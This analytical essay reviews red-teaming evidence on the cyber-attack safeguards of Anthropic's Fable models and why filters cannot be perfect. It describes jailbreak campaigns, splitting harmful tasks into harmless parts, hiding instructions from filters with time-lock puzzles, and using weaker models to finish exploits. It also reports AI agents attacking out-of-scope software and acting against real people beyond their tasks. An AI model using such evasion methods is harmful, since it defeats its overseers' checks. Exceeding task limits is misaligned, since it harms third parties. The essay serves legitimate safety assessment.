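Anthropic's automated attacker has up to 400 turns to get the protected model to complete a short task. In June, the attacker was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and most of them against Opus 4.6, which has no cyber safeguards that block answers.

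The comparison is more informative than the 5.4% alone because the same attacker faced all four models. But Fable 5's safeguards have a wider safety margin, so they probably also block some dual-use tasks that Opus 4.8's safeguards allow even without a jailbreak. Part of the drop is therefore probably not due to Fable's classifier being harder to fool.

Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and dual use. SC Media quotes the company's example of encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic also said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Anthropic may well be right, but the completed tasks weren't necessarily the simple ones. Its discussion of the result also doesn't give the number of tasks or runs behind the percentage.

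According to the September system card, each task in the test runs in an isolated environment and has a goal that software can check, such as encrypting a victim's files so that only the attacker can recover them. Other tasks involve stealing data, exploiting real published flaws, remotely controlling hacked machines and self-replication. Automatic checking avoids a problem in the 2025 contest on weapons questions, where some participants scored well by exploiting the grading.

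By then, Anthropic had changed the test by removing two tasks that no longer worked in its tighter sandbox, adding seven new ones, and upgrading the model that looks for cheating. It ran the new version eight times on each model, including Fable 5, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. These results can be compared with each other but not with the 5.4% from June.

### The bug bounty

Anthropic also runs a bug bounty with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests. In the public part, participants had made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak the modified Opus 4.8 by 5 June, which Anthropic thinks took on the order of 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two attempts each succeeded on a single task. Each time it was one of the simpler, more dual-use tasks, and participants had to tailor their approach to it.

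The private part was open only to people Anthropic had verified, and they attacked Fable 5 itself. None of their 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic then replaced the private contest with hourly paid work, partly because the contest was so difficult that participants might have lost interest.

The contest gave participants fewer tools than a serious criminal would have. They could write the system prompt, send several messages and use other AI models, as long as the protected model did all the key intellectual work. But they had no direct programming access, so they couldn't automate their attacks much, and they couldn't return to an earlier point after a block. Anthropic's own attacker could go back, and a paying customer who connects to Fable from their own software can both go back and automate attacks.

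The bounty is good evidence that casual attackers will fail, but five people working full time could match its thousand hours in five weeks. Those hours average 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts must have been quick tries or small changes to earlier ones.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and made the most progress towards a universal jailbreak. According to its statement in the June system card, its testers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacks, such as how to find and exploit flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic sessions, where the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. AISI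 was still modifying the attack and thought it might yet succeed.

By Anthropic's standard of several days, the result is mixed. The safeguards failed within hours on single questions and partly failed within three days on agentic work, but they held for complete long tasks. Anthropic had weighted the classifier's training towards long agentic sessions, which may be why the safeguards did best there. Long sessions also provide more chances to detect misuse. Answers to single questions are less dangerous than an agent that runs the whole attack, though a skilled person could still use them.

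AISI warned against using its times to compare Fable with other models. It had little time to test and spent some of that time adapting its methods to long agentic sessions, which were new to it. An attacker who already had suitable methods might have been faster. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5, so Anthropic decided to release it without knowing whether the improved attack would work.

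Another tester, whom Anthropic doesn't name, got a result that seems to contradict AISI's. Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, even when the tester added one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The tester rated Fable's cyber safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested. The results probably differ because public jailbreaks are old and Anthropic can train against them, whereas AISI's experts built a new one for this target. Resistance to known jailbreaks stops the many people who would copy a prompt from the internet, but not the most capable attackers.

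### Contracted testers of Fable 5

Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found one strategy that got the modified Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but none worked on other tasks. The company then spent about five more days trying to apply a published jailbreaking method. This produced some answers to single questions and limited progress on agentic tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

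At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, five eight-hour days of expert work would cost $8,000 on top of the earlier work, which is a real expense but not a prohibitive one. A criminal would have had little reason to pay it, because older models with weaker safeguards can usually do the same task. A method that also worked on harder targets would be worth far more, but Trajectory's result doesn't show whether this one would.

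Exploit writing is high-risk dual use, so this looks like a narrow harmful jailbreak under the definitions Anthropic published in July. But at the end of June, Anthropic had classed every reported Fable 5 jailbreak as minor. The two classifications are consistent if Anthropic's excludes attacks on the modified Opus 4.8.

10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to write ransomware, using established techniques, and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to risky words and also to the overall pattern of an attack, once enough pieces had appeared together. That is some evidence against Suiche's suspicion that the model uses a keyword filter, although 10a Labs was studying attacks and Suiche was complaining about harmless requests. A third company, ALICE, found that the safeguards blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete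 any of the tasks.

### Fable 5.1

For the September release, Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 itself for roughly 74 hours and sent it over 6,500 requests. Each task required reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak.

The testers reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks, which Anthropic checked against the transcripts. One involved finding and repairing a flaw, which Anthropic's rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had collected material through requests that the rules also allow, without revealing the target or the overall aim to Fable. When they stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them. Six of these ten sessions produced no working exploit.

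In the remaining four cases, the testers got a working exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. In three of them, the weaker model assembled the exploit from general material that Fable had written. In the fourth, which concerned Log4Shell, Fable wrote some of the components and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that directed the attack at its target.

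How bad this is depends on how much Fable contributed. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable, in which case using it only made more work for the testers. This is plausible because all the flaws were public. Anthropic could test it by giving the weaker model the same tasks and testers for the same number of hours, without Fable. It made a similar comparison for the Amazon report.

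10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts against Fable 5.1 and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that it trained partly on techniques from its contests. Unlike the other two companies, Gray Swan wrote its own tasks, so its results depend less on Anthropic's idea of what to test. In 24 scenarios, Shade gave Fable a single file of code with a known flaw. It got Fable to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic permits, but it never got a working exploit. Shade also tried to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful answers to two dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

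It is hard to tell from these results whether the safeguards improved between June and September. Trajectory Labs got a Firefox exploit in June and nothing comparable from Fable 5.1 alone, but in June it was attacking a different model. Anthropic's automated attacker had similar results against both versions of Fable under the same conditions. Even an unchanged result is an achievement, because it means Anthropic removed some unnecessary blocks on defensive work without making the safeguards noticeably easier to break, at least for that attacker.

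### Fable 5.2

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, although they block less. The most direct way to check would be to run the automated attacker on both versions, as Anthropic did in September. The same robustness also gives somewhat less protection than before, because the new model is better at hacking and each successful jailbreak can therefore do more damage.

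AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before its release, according to Help Net Security. Such tests can show what the model is able to do and how it behaves, but they don't measure how well Fable's classifiers resist an attacker. The findings of METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, concerned how far the model could automate AI research, according to thezvi.

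### What a run of failures can rule out

Several of these tests ended without a single success. If each try succeeds with the same small probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that n tries all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a tester makes n attempts and all of them fail, the success rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The chance of n failures in a row is about e^(−np), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3. After 300 failures, the success rate is therefore below about 1%, with the same confidence.

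A similar calculation works when there are a few successes. For two successes, the limit is about 6.3/n.

| Test | Tries | Successes | Highest plausible success rate, if tries are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, modified Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | 2 | 0.006% |
| Private bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | 0 | 0.15% |
| Gray Swan's harmful questions, Fable 5.1 | 100 questions | 0 | 3% |
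| Gray Swan's code scenarios, Fable 5.1 | 24 scenarios | 0 working exploits | 12% |

Even taken at face value, these limits are weaker than they look. If the true success rate were 0.15%, which 2,000 failures can't rule out, another 2,000 submissions would have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

The submissions weren't independent either. Someone whose message is blocked often changes a few words and sends it again, and if the idea behind it is bad, all the variants fail. Suppose 40 people made the 2,000 submissions and each tried 50 variants of one idea. The contest would then have tested about 40 ideas, and the limit would be about 7% per idea instead of 0.15% per submission.

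Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. AISI's testers could get only single answers at first, but two days later they could sometimes get several steps of an attack. An average over all their attempts would hide this improvement, because the early failures helped produce the later successes. Trajectory's 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 also shouldn't be counted as 6,500 separate attempts, because a single exploit may take dozens of requests and the testers chose each request based on earlier answers.

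The success rate per attempt matters least for a universal jailbreak, because someone has to find it only once, even if that takes 100,000 attempts. They can then reuse and share it until the developer notices and retrains the classifier.

Fable 5's safeguards look weaker when results are counted by team instead of by attempt. Apart from the bounty, five outside groups attacked the safeguards or close copies of them. AISI and Trajectory Labs made substantial progress, while 10a Labs, ALICE and the unnamed partner did not. Five groups are too few for a reliable percentage, and they had different tasks and amounts of time, but two in five is still a better guide than two in 100,000 to a skilled, well-funded team's chances.

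### How closely the tests resemble real attacks

Simple tasks can make the safeguards look worse than they are. In the Chrome sessions described earlier, the safeguards flagged exploit attempts after an average of 27 turns, and a short task may end before there is enough evidence to flag it. Many simple tasks also have innocent uses, so they provide weaker evidence of harm. And if an older model can already do the task, an attacker gains little by getting Fable to do it.

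The same tasks can also make the safeguards look better than they are. Testers usually had to get the protected model to do the whole job, or at least all of the key intellectual work. A real attacker doesn't care which model does the work and will do the difficult step by hand if that is quicker. The four exploits that testers built from Fable 5.1's material with a weaker model's help would probably have counted as failed attempts under the bounty's rules.

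Real attackers risk losing their accounts, which testers mostly don't. Anthropic expects its testers to trigger thousands of blocks, but a customer who did so might be banned. According to Help Net Security, the safeguards on the 5.2 models monitor usage across many requests to detect patterns of misuse. An attacker can open new accounts, but the red-teaming figures don't include the time and money this takes.

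The model may also notice that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In red teaming, the suspicion could make a model more willing to attack a target it takes for a simulation, or more likely to refuse if it thinks its safety is being tested. The classifiers are separate systems, so the model's suspicions affect them only through what it writes and, for the probe, its activations.

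### Comparable evidence on OpenAI's models

OpenAI has also published jailbreak results. Its system card for GPT-5.2, an older model, reports an adapted version of StrongReject, an academic test that inserts known jailbreaks into test requests to see whether they get past the model's refusals. The test isn't specific to hacking, and it uses known jailbreaks, as did the test on which Fable 5 scored 0%. It doesn't measure how many days an expert team would need to get an exploit past OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

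AISI has tested more recent OpenAI models with their cyber classifiers switched off. In one simulated security test, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the permitted scope. It completed a supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but with the classifiers off, it could not test whether they would.

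In December 2026 AISI published a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

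These results measure the models' skill, so they show only what is at stake if the safeguards fail. Both Astra models are on general sale with the standard safeguards. If someone could reliably get past those safeguards, an attack on a small network of this kind might cost a few hundred dollars in computing. Estimating how likely that is requires red teaming like that done on Fable, with the classifiers on and expert attackers given days to work.

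### Who can check the results

Nearly everything known about these tests of Fable comes from Anthropic's own system cards. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined how transparent and verifiable the June card is. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre did not test the models, so it could assess how Anthropic reports its results but not whether they are right.

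Outsiders could not repeat the red teaming without the tasks, the transcripts and the exact version of the safeguards that the testers attacked. Anthropic has good reason to keep much of this private, since a transcript of a successful jailbreak shows others how to carry it out. But readers then have to rely on the company's judgement on important points. In September, for example, Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic decided that all of them involved only requests its rules allow. Someone with access to the transcripts might agree, or might think some of the requests should have raised suspicion.

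Anthropic could publish more without helping attackers. It could say how many tasks were in its internal test, how many succeeded, what type each success was, how long ALICE worked and who the unnamed partner was. None of these details would reveal a technique.

AISI's findings are more credible than a company's summary of its contractors' work, because AISI is a government body and Anthropic printed the findings in AISI's own words, including the unfavourable ones. But AISI depended on Anthropic for early access and had only a short time to test before the launch. Contractors also depend on Anthropic for payment, and most of them worked on tasks that Anthropic had chosen.

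The choice of tasks affects what testers find. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to look for flaws in code, which wasn't among the tasks Anthropic listed for its red teamers in June. A contractor who stuck to the list could have worked for weeks without reporting the behaviour that led to the suspension. People without a contract can test whatever they like on the product customers use. But they can't see why the safeguards let an answer through, and they may not know which model produced it. Anthropic disputed Pliny's screenshots on that point.

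Testing has also become riskier. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what the task called for. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet controls, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

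Fable 5.1 came out in September, and Anthropic's account of its robustness testing includes no findings from AISI. The pause may be one reason. Tighter controls also make a test less like a real attack, because an agent without full internet access can't do everything a criminal's agent could.

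## Why a filter cannot be perfect

Even if red teams keep failing to break Fable's safeguards, an attacker may still find a method nobody has tried. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Three arguments support this view. The first is based on the skill in the shared weights, the second on harmful tasks made up of harmless parts, and the third on a theorem about how much computation a filter needs.

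### The skill stays in the weights

Fable has the same hacking skill as Mythos, and neither refusal training nor classifiers remove it. According to this argument, the public product is safe only if its safeguards detect every harmful request.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that refusal training only changes the probabilities of a model's answers and doesn't remove the underlying skill. In this account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by some factor and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and a harmless one 80% of the time, and training multiplies the harmful answer's probability by 1/1,000. The new probability is 0.0002 / (0.0002 + 0.8), or about 0.025%, which is one try in 4,000. Further training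 can make the factor smaller, but the answer disappears only if the factor is zero. An attacker can also look for a prompt that gives the harmful answer a much higher starting probability.

A probability above zero proves little by itself, though, because language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability. Even a very weak model could in theory produce a working exploit by luck. The risk depends on whether an attacker can raise the probability to a useful level with a reasonable amount of time and money. Dutt and colleagues tested filters around several models and allowed the filters more and more queries. The measured rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. But they identified harm by keywords, which can flag a warning about malware as malware, so some of the remaining rate may be measurement error.

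Safeguards also do not always have to catch every harmful request to stop an attack. Many attacks take several steps, and blocking one of them may be enough. If an attack has ten steps and the filter has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, all ten get through about once in 1,000 attempts. In reality the chances are not independent, because a disguise that works on one step often works on the next. The attacker can also try again after a block.

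### Leaving the knowledge out

The argument from shared weights wouldn't apply to a model that had never learned to hack. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went part of the way towards such a model with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. Kimi is an open-weight model, so people can run it on their own computers without any filter Moonshot might add.

According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found cybersecurity material in the texts for mid-training, a later stage of training on selected data, and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept general programming.

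Moonshot then compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the other version scored 90.5%. Its failure rate was twice as high, at 19% compared with 9.5%, but it still achieved about nine-tenths of the other version's score and did better than its predecessor. Moonshot acknowledges that the model can still identify security flaws, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026).

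The removal was probably partial for two reasons. Much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary programming knowledge, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company also appears to have left the first and largest stage of training unchanged, so the model could still have learned about security there. The average difference of 9.5 points would understate the reduction in danger if Kimi mainly lost the ability to do the hardest tasks. Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

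Removing knowledge after training is even harder. Anthropic has written that, with existing methods, it can be hard to remove harmful content without damaging a model's other abilities, so it experimented with filtering information about weapons out of the training data instead.

A jailbreak cannot restore a skill that a model's weights lack, but anyone who downloads an open model can use whatever skills remain in it.

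### Tasks made of harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a filter checking one exchange at a time can judge every exchange correctly and still fail to prevent harm, if a user can divide a harmful task into harmless requests and combine the answers. Similarly, a burglar could ask a locksmith how a certain lock works, ask a neighbour when the owners will be away, and book a van for that day, and each person's answer would be harmless on its own.

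*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) states the condition formally:

(q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₙ) ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

Here the q's are the separate requests, h is a harmful aim, and ⊨ means "achieves". The requests together achieve the aim, but no single request does. This differs from a jailbreak, which works because a safeguard makes a mistake. Training a more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the classifier has made no mistakes.

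The argument holds only when every part of the task is harmless. Many tasks include a harmful step, such as writing an exploit, which the filter can block. A developer can also widen the safety margin until the filter blocks most of the useful parts. But Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proved in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that any mechanism that guarantees a limit on how much harmful information an attacker can piece together must also make the model less useful to honest users, because both groups need some of the same information.

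The argument also assumes that the filter considers each exchange separately. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how hard the parts of a harmful task are to detect under that condition. It measured the chance that a detector gives a random prompt from a harmful task a higher score than one from a harmless task, where 50% is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, scored 71% on jailbreaks but only 60% on parts of harmful tasks. After further training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 89% on jailbreaks and 76% on parts.

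Reading the model's activations may not solve this problem. When Brown and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 3 8B, jailbreak prompts lay near the openly harmful questions, while the parts mostly lay near harmless ones. This is only a two-dimensional plot of one small model, but the result is expected, because if a request really is harmless, its activations need not contain any sign of harm for a probe to detect.

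Fable's safeguards look beyond single requests, but an attacker can divide the work among sessions or accounts. This takes more effort and leaves other traces.

Finally, the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. In the extreme case, a model that outputs single letters can supply every part of any program, but this is useless to someone who doesn't already know the program. People who can plan an attack themselves therefore gain the most from this approach, unless another model can do the planning.

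### How much the strong model adds

If an attacker has to get the crucial step somewhere else, the strong model may not have added much. Brown and colleagues measure its contribution as:

uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of a weak, unguarded model alone

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured how often models succeeded, alone and together, on tasks that asked for programs with deliberate security flaws. The strong model, Claude 3 Opus, never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded in 43% of cases, although Opus did only work that was harmless by itself. With Mixtral 8x7B as the weak model, adding Opus raised the success rate only from 25% to 31%. The tasks were programming exercises, and another language model graded the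 results.

Brown and colleagues found large uplift on 50 biology questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, but an attacker who asked it about harmless parts of the questions got 50.6% right. The researchers had selected questions that weak models usually got wrong, so the test shows how large the uplift can be on suitable tasks, not how large it usually is. On cybersecurity questions, the uplift was modest.

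Success rates can miss smaller gains in knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues proposed a measure in 2024 that compares an attacker's confidence in the right answer before the exchange, p₁, with the confidence afterwards, p₂:

information gained = p₂ × log(p₂ / p₁)

With natural logarithms, an attacker whose confidence rises from 25% to 90% gains 0.9 × log(3.6), or about 1.15. A rise from 80% to 90% gains about 0.11. Multiplying by the final confidence, p₂, keeps the score low when the attacker is still almost certainly wrong. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is a ninefold increase but gains only about 0.02.

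The reply about uplift is convincing when the harmful step is the hard one. Jones and colleagues point out that many malicious tasks combine difficult but harmless work with an easy malicious step. Blocking that step accomplishes little, because a weak model can do it.

In attacks on well-defended software, the step a filter blocks is often the hard one. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier open model, failed to gain full control in any of 41 tasks on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The strongest closed models, with their system-level safeguards off, succeeded in 20 on average. An attacker who could get only the harmless parts of such an exploit from Fable could not have relied on Kimi K3 to finish it. This protection weakens as open models improve, and easier targets are already less protected. Testers at Trajectory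 Labs used a weaker model to build exploits for public flaws from material that Fable had written.

Training on harmless answers can also make the weak model itself stronger. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in dangerous chemistry capability between the open model and an unrestricted one.

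### A theorem about filters

The arguments so far depend on what particular models and attackers can do. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fast filter could in principle protect any model. Their filter reads each prompt before the model does and either rejects it or passes it on. It must accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

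One proof, stated informally, shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of producing harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, however many computers work on it. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. For a tiny example, start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, and the last one, 16, is the solution. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 has a shortcut. Squaring ten times means raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, only the remainder of 1,024 divided by 60 matters. That remainder is 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16.

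In a real puzzle, the number that replaces 77 is too large for anyone to factor, and there are far more squarings. The person who made the puzzle knows the factors and can use the shortcut. Everyone else has to do the squarings in order, because each one needs the result of the one before.

In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful instruction. The model has time to solve it but the filter does not, and without the solution the prompt looks like an innocent one. Formally, a number t sets how many steps the model can take, and a filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is an exponent between 0 and 1, can do only slightly better than guessing. The model also answers innocent prompts almost exactly as an ordinary model would, so testing it on ordinary prompts would be very unlikely to reveal the weakness.

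Ball and colleagues concluded that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. On this view, a simple filter can't reliably supervise a much more capable model, because recognising the danger may take as much thought as producing the answer.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends on several assumptions, and some fit Fable better than others.

| Assumption | Main objection | Does it hold for Fable? |
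|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Nobody has proved this, and quantum computers would break the best-known kind | Probably, for now |
| Innocent prompts vary widely | A product that accepts only a few fixed requests avoids the problem | Yes |
| The filter does much less computation than the model | A developer can pay for a larger filter | Clearly for the probe; less clearly for the classifier |
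| The model solves the puzzle and obeys the hidden instruction | The proof uses a model built to do this | Unknown |
| The filter can't read the model's internals | A probe can | No |

The theorem may apply only to filters that do far less computation than the model. If t were 10¹² and ε were 0.5, it would cover only filters limited to far fewer than a million steps. A classifier that did a fifth as much computation as the model would far exceed that limit. The theorem would cover many more filters if ε were close to 1, but it does not give a value for ε. A developer could also use a filter as large as the model, as Anthropic did in its 2025 prototype, but this would cost much more to run.

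The theorem establishes that no fast filter works for every possible model, but a fast filter could still work well on a particular one. The proof constructs a special model, so it doesn't establish that Fable has the same weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) states the result more broadly, saying that any safety system with fewer resources than its model will always be vulnerable.

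Ball and colleagues reply that flaws which look contrived in theory have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum, a system for digital contracts. Quanta Magazine also reports that Jaiden Fairoze and other researchers exploited the same difference in computing power to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. The principle therefore matters in practice, though those chatbots had different safeguards from Fable's.

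The theorem about prompts also doesn't cover a filter that reads the answer. Ball and colleagues proved a separate result for that case, which applies even to filters that compute for longer than the model. But it assumes that the harm is very hard to compute from the answer. The harm in a working exploit is usually easier to recognise, since anyone can run the code on a test machine. An attacker might get the model to disguise its answer, but Anthropic found that such methods often made the model less capable.

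Fable's probe is the clearest exception, because it reads the model's activations. If the model uncovers a hidden instruction and acts on it, the activations must contain some trace of it, which the probe might detect before the model finishes its answer. However, a linear probe detects only patterns similar to those in its training examples, and the trace of an unfamiliar attack may look different. Glukhov and colleagues did not cover such methods in their 2023 results, but warned that it could be hard to guarantee that they work.

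The later version of the theorem paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), supports this part of Fable's design. It concludes that filtering requires both access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's. Fable's probe has that access but uses very little computation of its own. It is not known whether that is enough, and only attacks designed to fool the probe can provide much evidence.

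### When an imperfect filter is good enough

Computer security has long relied on imperfect safeguards. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a forbidden way. Antivirus software is still useful because it catches a lot of real malware and forces attackers to keep changing their programs. Glukhov and colleagues drew a similar lesson for language models and recommended treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

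None of the three arguments shows that breaking Fable's safeguards is cheap. Anthropic says its classifiers make successful jailbreaks very costly, and that other layers of defence limit the damage when one succeeds. Such a barrier deters an attacker who wants money if:

C > v × D

C is the cost of finding a jailbreak, v is what the attacker expects to earn from it per day, and D is the number of days before the developer blocks it. If a jailbreak costs $50,000 to find and earns $5,000 a day, the developer has to block it within ten days to keep the attacker from profiting. If attackers share or sell the technique, v is their combined earnings, so the developer has less time.

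The developer must therefore notice successful attacks and respond quickly. Failed attempts make attacks easier to notice, because blocks draw attention to an account. An attack made up entirely of harmless requests may trigger no blocks, so D could be very long. To detect such an attack, the developer would need evidence from many requests or from victims.

The barrier only has to last until attackers can get the same capability more easily elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That delay is useful if defenders use it to find and repair flaws that would otherwise still be open to attackers when it ends.

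The cost of finding a jailbreak deters a government's hackers less, because they may not need to make a profit and can pay for months of expert work. It is also not enough of a deterrent when a single successful jailbreak could do intolerable damage, for example by revealing an unknown flaw in the software that controls a power grid. Blocking the jailbreak a few days later would then be too late. A developer that considered such an outcome likely would have to keep the skill out of the public weights or withhold the model.

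## How large the gap is

An imperfect filter still takes something away from an attacker, and the gap is a way of expressing how much. For a given set of harmful tasks:

gap = R − P(e)

R is the share of the tasks that a user can complete with the restricted configuration. P(e) is the largest share that an attacker can complete with the public configuration after effort e, which covers time, money and skill. More effort can't lower P(e), because the attacker can still use any method that takes less. The gap between R and P(e) is therefore widest when nobody tries to get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak that left the model as capable as before would reduce the gap to zero.

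Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mythos completes 90% of a set of tasks. Fable completes 5% of them when the requests are undisguised, 8% when the user copies jailbreaks from the internet, and 40% when an expert team has a week to jailbreak it. The gap between the models is then 85 points without a jailbreak attempt, 82 with a casual attacker and 50 with a skilled one.

Anthropic's published results are enough to estimate the gap only when nobody is trying to jailbreak the model. Its automated attacker's 5.4% success rate against Fable 5 can't be subtracted from Mythos's exploit scores, because the attacker worked on different and mostly easier tasks. The expert teams got single answers and parts of attacks from Fable or close copies of it, but nobody has converted their results into a success rate on the tasks used to score Mythos. Anthropic could measure the gap under attack by giving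 a red team a week to get Fable to write a set of exploits that Mythos can write and older models can't. Some gap might remain even after a successful jailbreak, since jailbreaks can make a model less capable.

### What Mythos can do with its safeguards off

Tests of Mythos without its blocking system measure the restricted end of the gap. In the Firefox test, which asks for a working exploit based on a known crash, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%.

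*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) argues that exploitation is a series of increasingly powerful abilities, and that tests which count a crash as success leave out the hard part. The benchmark gives the model a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that repairs it, then records how many of 16 steps the model completes towards full control of the program. It covers 41 flaws. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 steps when it worked without interruption, and 12.61 when the test software told it to keep trying each time it stopped early. It wrote a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%.

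In both tests, the model starts with a known flaw, so R would probably be lower for a complete attack in which it also had to find the flaw and avoid detection. The tests are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. thezvi says Mythos 5.2 has essentially saturated ExploitBench. But ExploitGym, a larger collection of 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, can still show improvement. Mythos 5.2 exploited 341 of them, though some may be impossible to exploit. Anthropic reports that scores on another cybersecurity test, CyScenarioBench, rose from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% for Mythos 5.2.

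The gap also depends on the kind of work. When models had to find and exploit new flaws in open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 made some progress in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Opus 5, but it reached the top score on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. The difference was also modest when models had to rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic has chosen to leave little or no gap in searching source code, which it lets Fable do, and the safeguards mostly block exploit writing.

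### What a blocked user gets

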